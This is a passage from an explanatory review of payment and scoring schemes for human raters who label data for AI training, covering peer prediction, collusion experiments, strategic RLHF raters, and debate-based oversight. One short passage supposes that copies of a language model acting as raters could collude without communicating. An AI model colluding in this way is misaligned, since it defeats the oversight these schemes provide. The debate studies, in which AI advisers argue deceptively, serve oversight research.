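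Lehmann also reviews two trials of the peer truth serum, the rule that pays more for agreeing on an unusual answer. Students graded one another's work in one trial, and online workers answered questions about themselves in the other. The researchers in both trials explained the rule's basic features to participants and found small but significant improvements in data quality. It isn't clear how well participants understood the explanation. In a separate trial, the first to explain a peer prediction rule's payments fully, players learned to coordinate on dishonest answers.

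A developer can more safely tell raters that honesty pays under a proper scoring rule than under a truth serum. With a truth serum, the claim is true only if the other raters are honest and their beliefs fit the theory. Paying only the top third of raters, as many of these trials did, makes the claim even less reliable.

The theory can fail badly in practice. In a survey of energy experts that Lehmann criticizes, forecasting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% earned a high truth-serum score, while forecasting a rise of 26–50% earned a negative one. An expert who honestly expected a rise of 40% would have scored higher by reporting either of the other two ranges. Someone who answers one survey will never find this out, but annotators who work for the same company for months may compare their scores and stop believing what the company tells them.

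Lehmann concludes that nobody can yet recommend these methods for use in science, policy or business. Simply asking people and paying them a flat fee often works well, so a complex scoring rule is worth using only if it does enough better to outweigh the confusion it causes.

### Fourteen ways of paying for content ratings

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) reports the experiment most like annotation work. The researchers hired workers from an online labour market to analyse content and assigned them to different schemes for encouraging good work. *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, by Horton and Shaw, lists fourteen schemes, including the truth serum. Some were free, such as a warning that somebody would review the answers, an appeal to do the right thing and a personal message with a photograph. Others paid workers for accuracy or for agreeing with other workers,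 fined them for errors or disagreement, or let them bet on their own answers.

The researchers called the truth serum and the fine for disagreement "two clear front-runners" in a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). According to Lehmann, the truth-serum group was also more accurate than workers paid directly for accuracy, which would be odd if people responded only to the payment formula. Social appeals made no measurable difference.

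A fine for disagreement and a truth serum have little in common mathematically. The fine gives workers a reason to guess the majority's answer, which Prelec designed the truth serum to avoid. But as Shaw and colleagues concluded, both make workers think about how other people will answer, with money at stake. Perhaps imagining another reader makes a worker look at the material again.

Both schemes may help less elsewhere. The best of fourteen schemes usually owes some of its result to luck. For one outcome, Horton and Shaw report figures that work out to an average score of 0.78 under the schemes they group as incentives and 0.65 in the control group. That gain is worthwhile, but it pools several schemes and doesn't isolate the effect of the truth serum. Accuracy also varied considerably with the difficulty of the question. A fine for disagreement does no harm when most workers can find the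 right answer, but it would punish the few who are right on a comparison that most get wrong.

The experiment measured accuracy, so it can't separate the effects of honesty and effort. Effort seems the more likely explanation, since the workers had nothing obvious to gain by lying about the material.

### Paying for effort

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, measured effort directly and explained their payment rule in full. Their rule asks a single question and treats the answer as a bet:

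payment = share of people who give your answer − share expected beforehand

Suppose people normally like 65% of condolence messages. If 75% of raters like a particular message, those who say "like" earn ten points and those who say "dislike" lose ten. Honesty is an equilibrium for the same reason as in other kinds of peer prediction, provided raters accept the developer's figure of 65%.

The researchers recruited 210 American students through Prolific. Each saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls, and tried to guess which box a virtual coin toss had selected. In one pair, participants knew that the boxes held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls between them and that the left box had more than half of the yellow ones. They could guess straight away, or first count the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros. A correct count let them see one ball from the selected box.

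Seeing this ball is like reading the patch. If the left box has 80 yellow balls out of 100 and the right box has 40, seeing one ball raises the chance of picking the correct box from 50% to 70%.

One group of students received a flat £3.25. A second gained 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third could gain or lose similar amounts through peer betting. For example, if 82% of people picked the left box and the expected share was 60%, everyone who picked it gained 22p.

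| Payment | Increase in how often people did the counting, compared with a flat fee | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| For correct picks | 23 percentage points | 13 to 33 |
| Peer betting | 16 percentage points | 5 to 27 |

Adjusting for age, sex and other differences lowers the estimate for peer betting to 14 points. Excluding people who failed a quiz about the payment hardly changes either estimate. Peer betting therefore produced roughly two thirds of the extra effort that payment for accuracy did, without using the right answers. Many people on the flat fee also did the counting.

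The stakes were small. In the example, looking at a ball is worth an average of 8p to someone paid for accuracy (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20), and the same under peer betting if everybody else looks at a ball too. But if half of the other participants pick without looking, in proportion to the expected shares, the left box attracts only 70% of picks when it is the correct one, instead of 80%, and looking is worth 4p. Under peer betting, careless raters therefore reduce what everyone else gains from being careful, which doesn't happen when a developer scores raters against outcomes.

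In a second experiment, Baillon and colleagues asked people in Britain during the pandemic whether they had broken safety guidelines, for instance by standing too close to someone in a queue. They let participants bet on whether more people had done so than in the previous week. According to Lehmann, this raised admissions by 10%. The researchers checked that people weren't just reacting to the previous week's figures. Nobody knows what participants actually did, but most people would rather hide a violation than invent one, so the increase probably reflects greater honesty or more effort to remember.

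Participants in that experiment also said they understood the survey less well with the bets than without them. A separate trial of a very similar betting rule found no effect on truthful reporting. Peer betting looks promising for simple yes-or-no questions, but one good experiment on counting zeros is limited evidence.

### Predicting better forecasters

Reciprocal scoring has the strongest evidence on accuracy in forecasting. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed it for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. The procedure is simple:

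1. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The closer the prediction is to that median, the larger the prize.

The method depends on forecasters believing that the people in the other group are accurate and hard-working, because then their own best estimate of the truth is the best guide to what the other group will say. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic has a reason to report a forecast more optimistic than their own estimate.

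A forecaster who finds obscure evidence might also leave it out of the forecast, because the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Laziness is harder to prevent. Suppose three forecasters win a prize if their forecasts of future pandemic deaths all match. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, or all skip the research and answer zero. Either way, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the research regardless, and if anyone who does the research expects others who do it to reach the same answer. A prize for the best written reasoning gives forecasters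 another reason to do the research.

Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on ten forecasting questions whose answers they could later check, with 1,284 people from Prolific. One group forecast without scores. A second earned money according to a proper scoring rule. The third, the reciprocal scoring group, earned money for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say. Both scored groups were more accurate than the unscored one. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than proper scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant.

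Lehmann adds that the two scored groups spent about the same amount of time on the questions and consulted about as many sources. Participants therefore seem to do as much work when their pay is based on a panel's forecasts as when it is based on the truth. The researchers explained the general idea of each rule with examples but did not give the exact formula, which may have avoided the problem with numbers in the urn experiment.

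Participants in this trial predicted a panel of people who had better records than they did and had themselves earned money for accuracy, whereas in the method as its inventors describe it, participants predict one another. They could reasonably treat the panel's median as a stand-in for the truth, and they had no way to collude with the panel. Two groups of ordinary annotators predicting each other would have less reason for trust, and the trial doesn't show how they would do.

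The version in the trial may suit AI developers better. A developer could ask a few experienced maintainers to forecast whether a random sample of patches will survive, and pay ordinary programmers for predicting the maintainers' median forecast. The programmers would be paid within days, even for patches the project never adopts, but they would have no reason to correct a mistake they expected the maintainers to make.

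Karger and colleagues also used the full method with two teams of superforecasters, who estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar and implied large differences between policies. That makes the answers look less arbitrary, though two teams with the same background can make the same error.

Another trial in Lehmann's review supports scoring forecasts against a group's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues asked people to forecast low-probability events, which are hard to score because they rarely happen. Compared with leaving forecasts unscored, scoring each person against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier rule did.

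### Skill

Payment can't help a rater who has no means of finding the answer. Lehmann notes at least six times that the participants in a study did barely better than random guessing. In such a study, a good payment rule will produce the same results as a useless one. Shaw and colleagues found that, whatever the cause, workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every incentive scheme.

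A developer can use the scores to choose raters instead of to motivate them. Lehmann describes an analysis in which researchers used five peer prediction rules to score forecasters from old tournaments, then combined the forecasts of only the top-scoring 10%. In many of the datasets, this was slightly more accurate than combining everyone's forecasts, and the choice of rule made little difference. Since these rules don't require known outcomes, a developer could identify promising raters in their first week, before any of their 30-day forecasts had resolved.

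Scoring raters against other forecasters is most useful when the raters have a short record. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock combined these scores with ordinary scores on resolved questions, and found that the combination predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than the ordinary scores alone. The advantage shrank as more questions resolved, and it also depended on the data. The scores against other forecasters predicted accuracy very well in one tournament and poorly in another.

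The forecasters in those tournaments did not know that anyone would later rank them by how their answers related to other people's. If a developer told annotators that their jobs depended on such a ranking, some would try to predict one another's answers instead of the event.

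## Whether raters collude or steer the result

Raters whose pay depends on one another's answers can sometimes earn more by coordinating than by reading the responses, and they may be able to coordinate without talking to each other. Other raters may care less about the pay than about the finished model, and may lie to push its outputs toward their own views.

### Trick or treat

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) used a story about Halloween to study coordination. Some children visit a house, and each secretly receives one sweet. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, or type B, where 70% are M&M's. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got, and pays them based on their own answer and another child's. Like a developer who asks raters whether they like a condolence message, the clown can't check the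 answers.

| | Other child says "M&M's" | Other child says "gummy bears" |
|---|---|---|
| You say "M&M's" | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You say "gummy bears" | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A child with an M&M thinks there is a 59% chance that another child has one too. If the others are honest, this child expects 92 cents for telling the truth and 67 cents for lying, while a child with a gummy bear expects 90 cents and 57 cents. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which children earn an average of 91 cents.

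But if every child says "M&M's" regardless of what they received, each gets $1.50, and a child who breaks the pattern gets 30 cents. If they all say "gummy bears", each gets $1.20, and a child who breaks the pattern gets 10 cents. These are uninformative equilibria, meaning that no child gains by answering differently from the rest and the clown learns nothing about the house. Jurca and Faltings showed in 2009 that any rule that compares a rater's answer with one other person's answer to the same question has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than answering honestly.

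Gao and colleagues had nearly 2,000 American online workers play this game for real money. Each group stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, with new sweets each round. Players couldn't communicate, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The researchers ran five versions of the game, or treatments.

| Treatment | Players per game | Payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
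| 1 | 3 | As in the table above | About 46% of games ended with everyone saying "M&M's", and about 5% with everyone honest |
| 2 | 3 | $1.50 for any match, $0.10 otherwise | 36% ended with everyone saying "gummy bears", and under 4% with everyone honest |
| 3 | 4 | Giving the same answer as everyone else pays less than switching | No game ended with everyone honest |
| 4 | 4 | $0.15 each if all answers match, about $0.50 on average for honesty | No game ended with everyone honest |
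| 5 | 1 | $0.90 per round for any answer | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

In treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone said "M&M's" rose from 8% at the start to 46% at the end. In treatment 2, both unanimous answers paid the same, but players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some said afterwards that they had done this deliberately.

Treatments 3 and 4 made unanimous answers unattractive, and players mostly avoided them but didn't become honest. In treatment 3, more than half of the players used a strategy close to answering at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

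This is good evidence that people can find uninformative equilibria without discussing them, but the experiment made them unusually easy to find. Players had the payment table in front of them, played with the same people throughout, and had read that they were free to claim either sweet. Honest reporting also took no effort, since players only had to repeat what was on the screen. That favours flat pay, because raters paid a flat fee to read two long responses may skip the reading. The flat-pay players also played alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of watching other people.

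### A task that takes effort

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, criticised the Halloween experiment for testing a repeated game instead of work that takes effort. They asked online workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. To tempt workers into guessing, they told some of them that images contained 60 devices on average. The table shows how far those workers' average count was from the correct count.

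| Payment | Error |
|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 5.6 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for matching another worker | 3.3 |
| 1 cent, plus a simplified peer truth serum bonus | 0.8 |

Under the peer truth serum, workers earned a 6-cent bonus for matching another worker's count, but only 1 cent if that count was close to the suggested average. They could all have earned the larger bonus without counting by agreeing on an unusual number, but their answers peaked at the correct count. The improvement over flat pay was statistically significant, while the improvement over the simpler matching bonus narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

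These workers had little chance to coordinate, though, because they did the task once, didn't see one another's answers and could give any number. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, suggest that the large number of possible answers may explain why the two experiments disagree. Preference labelling is more like the experiment with sweets, because raters usually choose between two responses. Annotators also judge hundreds of comparisons, which gives them time to learn which answers pay best.

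Shnayder and colleagues simulated raters who start with a mixture of strategies and gradually switch to whichever ones earn more. Under output agreement, the raters could all end up giving one answer to everything, even when at least half of them started out honest. Miller and colleagues' scoring method had the same weakness. Rules that subtract the agreement expected by chance did much better, and with two possible answers, the raters ended up honest from every starting mixture.

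An example with the sweets in treatment 2 helps explain the difference. Suppose a player has an M&M, and some of the other players always say "gummy bears" while the rest are honest. If the clown pays only for matching, lying pays better once more than 15% of the others always say "gummy bears". If the clown subtracts chance agreement, matching those players earns nothing on average, because they give the same answer at every house. The player's expected payment then depends only on the honest players, so telling the truth pays better however few there are.

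Shnayder and colleagues also fitted their simulation to 325,523 grades that students gave one another in 17 online courses. Correlated agreement, which extends the subtraction to more than two answers, was among the most reliable methods for getting raters to be honest. A version of the peer truth serum also did well, but only when each assignment had many raters. The simulated raters could be honest, give the same grade every time, or shift and merge grades in a few simple ways, but they could not grade an essay by its length.

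### Agreeing on something easy to see

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that real students can coordinate their grades on an essay's length, formatting and grammar, which anyone can judge at a glance. If everyone grades by these features, the grades will agree and will also vary from essay to essay, so subtracting chance agreement doesn't prevent this.

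Suppose half of all condolence messages are longer than 100 words, and raters answer "like" for the long ones and "dislike" for the short ones. The table compares these raters with honest ones.

| Raters' strategy | Agreement on the same message | Agreement on different messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their honest opinion | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Go by length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

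Raters who go by length earn six times as much, without reading anything. A different formula can't reliably prevent this, and the proof is short:

1. The payment depends only on raters' answers.
2. If a cheap feature happens to vary in the same way as careful opinions, the formula pays the same for either.
3. Using the cheap feature takes less effort, so every rater is better off when they all use it.

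The proof covers rules that work with as few as three raters and don't require the developer to know how opinions are distributed. Most peer prediction rules meet both conditions.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's preferred remedy is to compare a random sample of answers with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pay a flat amount for the rest. Suppose reading a message takes 50 cents' worth of effort and raises a rater's expected pay by $5 if the developer checks that message. Checking one message in ten is just enough to make reading worthwhile, whatever the other raters do.

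Adding peer prediction for the unchecked messages makes this harder. Suppose it pays $1 per point and everybody else goes by length. A rater who reads carefully then gives up about 50 cents on every unchecked message. If p is the share of messages the developer checks, reading pays only when:

5p − 0.50 ≥ 0.50 × (1 − p)

The developer therefore has to check about 18% of the messages instead of 10%. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this result. For all the rules of this type that they knew of, a developer using peer prediction needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium as a developer without it needs to make honesty each rater's best choice. They assume that rewards are free to give, as grades are. A developer who pays cash could make fewer checks by paying raters more for each one.

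De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a way to make a few checks cover many students. A teacher checks a few students, then scores a second layer of students against the first, a third against the second, and so on. If the first layer has enough reason to be honest and all students know which layer they are in, honesty is the only equilibrium. A developer could do the same with a few senior annotators at the top.

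### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Asking a chatbot is another easy way to find an answer that other raters are likely to give. If two raters privately paste the same pair of responses into the same chatbot, they will probably get the same verdict, so their answers can match without any agreement between them.

There is some evidence that paid workers use chatbots this way. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, used language models to summarise texts. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups where people who label data for AI companies swap tips, including how to get existing AI models to do the work. Fast Company reports that Outlier, which recruits people to train AI models, has acted against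 contributors who submit ChatGPT's writing as their own. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), researchers increasingly recognise undisclosed chatbot use as a limitation of studies that rely on online workers.

Most of this evidence concerns written answers and doesn't show how often raters copy preference labels. Copied labels are also harder to detect than copied text, because a choice between A and B has no writing style to examine.

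Labels copied from a chatbot may still be accurate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' agreement with careful human annotators closely tracked those annotators' agreement with one another. Online workers agreed with the careful annotators less, even though the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage chatbot use. A rater who copies a chatbot may therefore give better labels than one who skims. But the developer could get the chatbot's opinion more cheaply by asking it directly, and five raters who copy the same chatbot provide only one opinion between them. Copied labels also mislead a developer who wants to know what people prefer, because they train the new model on an older model's preferences.

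Zhang and colleagues propose a payment that rewards raters only for information the chatbot doesn't supply. The developer first asks a chatbot to label the messages itself. It then uses a variant of correlated agreement:

score = agreement on the shared message − agreement on different messages that the chatbot labeled the same way

Suppose two raters copy their ratings from a chatbot that calls half the messages good. They always agree when they rate the same message. Under the ordinary rule, they also match half the time on different messages, so they score 0.50. Under the new rule, the developer compares their ratings of different messages only when the chatbot gave those messages the same label. The raters always match on these too, so they score zero.

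Honest raters still earn something if they agree for reasons the chatbot has missed. If the chatbot correctly identifies good and poor condolence messages 80% of the time, honest raters average 0.05 points, compared with 0.08 under the ordinary rule. If the chatbot is always right, they average zero, because their answers add no further information about the quality of the message. The method would therefore become harder to use as chatbots improve, since the developer would have to pay more per point to reward the same effort.

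Zhang and colleagues checked its assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models. When the developer used the same model as the cheaters, human answers shared more information beyond the chatbot's labels than the cheaters' answers did. That is enough to catch raters who copy the chatbot or answer at random some of the time, but not every rater who reads the responses and then mixes the chatbot's opinion with their own. Catching those raters may require many checks against known answers. The researchers simulated the cheaters, so the tests don't show how people would respond to the payment.

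The problem is probably worse when the raters are AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes peer prediction for training and evaluating language models, but acknowledges that its theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not several that collude. Two copies of the same model could coordinate without communicating, because each can predict that the other will reason the same way.

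Even when raters are human, one person may control several accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, and WhatsApp groups that teach labelers to keep several accounts. If a developer compares two accounts held by the same person, that person could give matching answers on both.

### Raters who want to change the model

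A rater with strong political views, or one who wants chatbots to write shorter answers, might lie even if paid a flat fee. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can work with two raters who care about different things.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles for an assistant. Style A is moderately detailed and warm, scoring 0.5 on each. Style B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on warmth. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 only warmth. The developer estimates how much each rater values each style and picks the one with the higher total.

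| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1's value if they pretend to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 pretends | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer picks style A. If rater 1 labels responses as though they disliked warmth as much as they liked detail, the developer picks style B, which rater 1 prefers. Rater 1 can exaggerate without stating any numbers, by rejecting the warmer response more often than they honestly would.

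In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else. A strategyproof method removes the incentive to misreport, because no rater can get a model they like better by doing so, whatever the others do. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of raters.

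The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. When there are at least three options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one voter or only choose between the same two options. A rule can also pick between such rules at random. Suppose the developer always follows one of ten raters. That rater's favourite style might be worth 1 to them and nothing to the rest, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to all ten. The developer would then choose a style with a total value of 1 instead of one with a total value of nearly 10.

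Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst of this trade-off with a method based on medians. The developer estimates a separate reward for each rater, takes the median weight that raters give to each feature, and allows for estimation error by planning for the worst plausible case. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three raters value detail at 1, 2 and 9, the third can claim 100 and the median will still be 2. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater labels, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

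This works only if the developer can adjust every feature independently. Real assistants don't allow that, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. The method also assumes that rewards are simple weighted sums of known features. The researchers prove that the result approaches the best possible total as raters and comparisons increase, but the proof assumes that the median rater's taste is close to the average. If two raters don't care about a feature and a third values it at 9, the average is 3 but the median is zero, so the developer would ignore the third rater's strong preference.

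### Giving accurate raters more influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use later evidence to decide how much each rater counts. Raters give a probability that one response is better than another. The developer trains on a weighted average of their answers, releases the model, and learns from customers' experience which response they actually prefer. It then updates each rater's weight:

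new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

This is the Brier rule, except that it rewards raters with influence instead of money. The constant α controls how quickly raters' weights fall. Suppose α is 0.1, and two raters start with equal weights but have average squared errors of 0.1 and 0.4. After 50 rounds, the more accurate rater has 82% of their combined weight.

Hao and Duan prove that, under their assumptions, raters do best by reporting honestly, and the weighted average eventually does about as well as the most accurate rater. Neither equal weighting nor taking the median ever achieves this. The result for the median seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions about what raters want. In Hao and Duan's model, raters want the developer to use their own answer, so under a median they all try to guess which answer will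 be in the middle. In the other model, raters care about how the assistant behaves, so they gain nothing just from being in the middle.

Hao and Duan assume that raters value weight for its own sake, which may not be true of real raters who want to steer a model. A rater who cares about one political issue could forecast accurately on everything else for months, build up a large weight, and then lie about that issue. Hao and Duan's assumption rules out this strategy, and they tested the method only on randomly generated preferences, not on raters with an agenda. The method also treats customers' preferences as the truth, even when customers prefer flattery.

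### Scoring raters against outcomes

Uninformative equilibria disappear when a developer pays raters for accurate outcome forecasts. If every rater says that every patch will survive, they all lose money on the patches that fail. Raters can still go by length or ask a chatbot, but they earn money from these shortcuts only if the shortcuts help predict the outcome.

Raters can still collude, though with less harmful results. Suppose one rater privately thinks a patch has a 60% chance of surviving and another thinks it has an 80% chance. Under the Brier rule, honest reports earn them a combined $1.80 if the patch survives and $1.00 if it doesn't. If they agree beforehand to both report 70%, they earn $1.82 or $1.02, two cents more either way. The average forecast is still 70%, so training on the average is unaffected. But the developer can no longer tell that the raters disagreed, or learn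 which is the better forecaster.

Scoring reduces the expected pay of raters who exaggerate forecasts to steer the model, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Suppose a rater wants the assistant to write shorter patches, and would pay 0.4 cents for every percentage point added to the forecast for patch A, the shorter of two. If the maximum Brier payment is $1, the rater does best to exaggerate by 20 points, which costs 4 cents in expected pay and is worth 8 cents to them. If the developer raises the maximum to $10, the best exaggeration falls to two points. Raters who state preferences for flat pay lose no money by exaggerating. The developer can also correct for exaggerated forecasts once the outcomes of enough short patches are known.

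A more serious threat is that raters may influence the outcome. Suppose a programmer who believes a patch has an 80% chance of surviving has permission to undo it. Honestly forecasting 80% earns an average of 84 cents. By forecasting 0% and then undoing the patch, the programmer earns $1, and the project loses a patch that probably worked. Raising the payments makes this worse because it also raises the reward for sabotage. Someone who wants to promote patch A could forecast 100% and then defend patch A against every attempt to remove it.

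One precaution is to hire raters who can't affect the outcome, but the people with permission to change a project often know it best. An AI developer could ask those people only about old patches, whose outcomes they can no longer change, and have outside programmers forecast the outcomes of new ones.

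## Whether scored predictions help on tasks raters cannot judge

A programmer who has never worked on a project can't influence whether its patches last, but may also have no idea which ones will. Payment can make this programmer honest and careful, but they still wouldn't know the code.

A proper scoring rule does at least reward raters for admitting ignorance. If 80% of patches survive and a rater can't tell the safe ones from the risky ones, the rater expects to score best by forecasting 80% for all of them. Every patch then gets the same training reward, so the forecasts do no harm. A rater asked for a preference must pick a patch anyway, and may well pick the one with the more confident description.

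This protection works only if raters know when they can't judge a task. A developer with a hard task also wants labels that are useful, not just harmless. Researchers have tried giving human judges better arguments, and have also tried replacing the judges with AI models that score one another.

### Judges who hadn't read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created a hard task by asking judges about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Each question came with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In a debate, two people who had read the story each argued for a different answer and could show the judge short verified quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one reader argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

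Judges gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored the final one:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

The researchers scored judges with the logarithmic rule, minus a small penalty for taking up time. Before the penalty, a judge who gives an answer a 50% chance of being right scores −1, and one who gives it 80% scores −0.32 if it is right and −2.32 if it is wrong. The researchers paid judges by the hour, so the scores decided only a judge's place on a leaderboard.

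| Who argued | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, in a debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Two copies of GPT-4, in a debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Judges in every row faced the same scoring rule, so the ten-point gap between the first two rows, though statistically significant (p = 0.04), doesn't measure the effect of scoring. Measuring that would have required another group to judge the same debates without being scored. The gap most likely arose because an opponent in the debates could expose a false claim or produce a missing quotation. The debates and consultancies also weren't perfectly matched, since the consultancies began about four months later.

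Judges on a hard task can be badly overconfident under a proper scoring rule. The average consultancy scored −1.24, worse than the −1 a judge would have scored by saying 50% at once and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of the −1.24. The judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, yet by this measure their probabilities were about as useful as saying 50% every time. Had they always put 74% on their chosen answer, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. Even after debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

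Michael and colleagues also classified the judges' mistakes, some of which had several causes. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Larger rewards for accuracy might prevent some of these errors, and the charge for extra rounds may have caused a few. But larger rewards wouldn't have shown judges the evidence that was missing in other cases. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

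How well debate works also depends on the debaters' skill. When GPT-4 argued, debates were no better than consultancies. It repeated quotations it had already used and rarely answered its opponent's points. Judges also spotted its lies easily. They did better when a lone GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) measured the calibration of 21 human judges with a Brier score. Accuracy and calibration varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies, because results with dishonest advisers varied widely. The smaller variation matters to a developer who can afford only one or two raters per comparison.

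### Contested claims and unfamiliar code

The story judges started with no opinion, but for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States with strong views on Covid-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of argument from one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again.

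Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who was wrong about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one ended with it only 49% of the time.

The judges' average squared error was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. Under the Brier rule, judges would therefore have earned less after a consultancy than by always answering 50%, and only slightly more after a debate.

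The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 participants to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Judges' accuracy before hearing any argument was similar in both sets of sessions, so the debate judges weren't much better informed, but they may have been more attentive. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Like the story experiment, this study compares two kinds of advice, so it can't show what scoring predictions would add.

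In both experiments the advisers had documents that the judges couldn't see. A gap in skill is harder to imitate. Researchers at New York University tried by asking people who couldn't program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with AI models arguing for one or both answers. They dropped the project after two pilots, each with five people and 20 sessions, because the models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, argued too badly for wrong answers. One adviser claimed that 14 is less than 5. Judges with a single adviser did so well that the task no longer resembled supervising an expert who could fool them, and at least one judge worked through the code step by step. The pilots are therefore not evidence against debate, and they provide no evidence about scoring.

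A judge may get better help from a joint search for the truth than from a contest between opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang et al., 2026) reports encouraging results from this approach. In all these designs, though, the judge improves by getting more information, and a scoring rule could only encourage the judge to use that information well.

AI models can also act as judges. In the Covid-19 study, GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debates, almost the same as the human judges. When the researchers gave it profiles matching the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, it reached 78.5%. A developer might therefore use models as raters on hard tasks, but would need a way to tell which of their judgments to trust.

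### Small models that score larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to this problem. Their idea is that an honest, informative answer helps a reader guess what others will say about the same question. A small model, the scorer, does the guessing:

1. Several larger models answer the same question.
2. The scorer estimates the probability of one model's answer without any help.
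3. The scorer reads a second model's answer and estimates the same probability again.
4. The second model earns points if its answer made the first one easier to predict.
5. The models swap roles until each answer has served as the clue for every other.

score = ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer)

Suppose the question is about a tax deadline, and the scorer gives the first answer a probability of 1% without seeing the second answer. If reading the second answer raises this to 4%, the second model scores ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If the second answer invents a deadline and lowers the probability to 0.5%, the second model scores ln(0.5/1), or about −0.69. Real answers run to hundreds of words, so the probabilities are far smaller, but the score depends only on their ratio.

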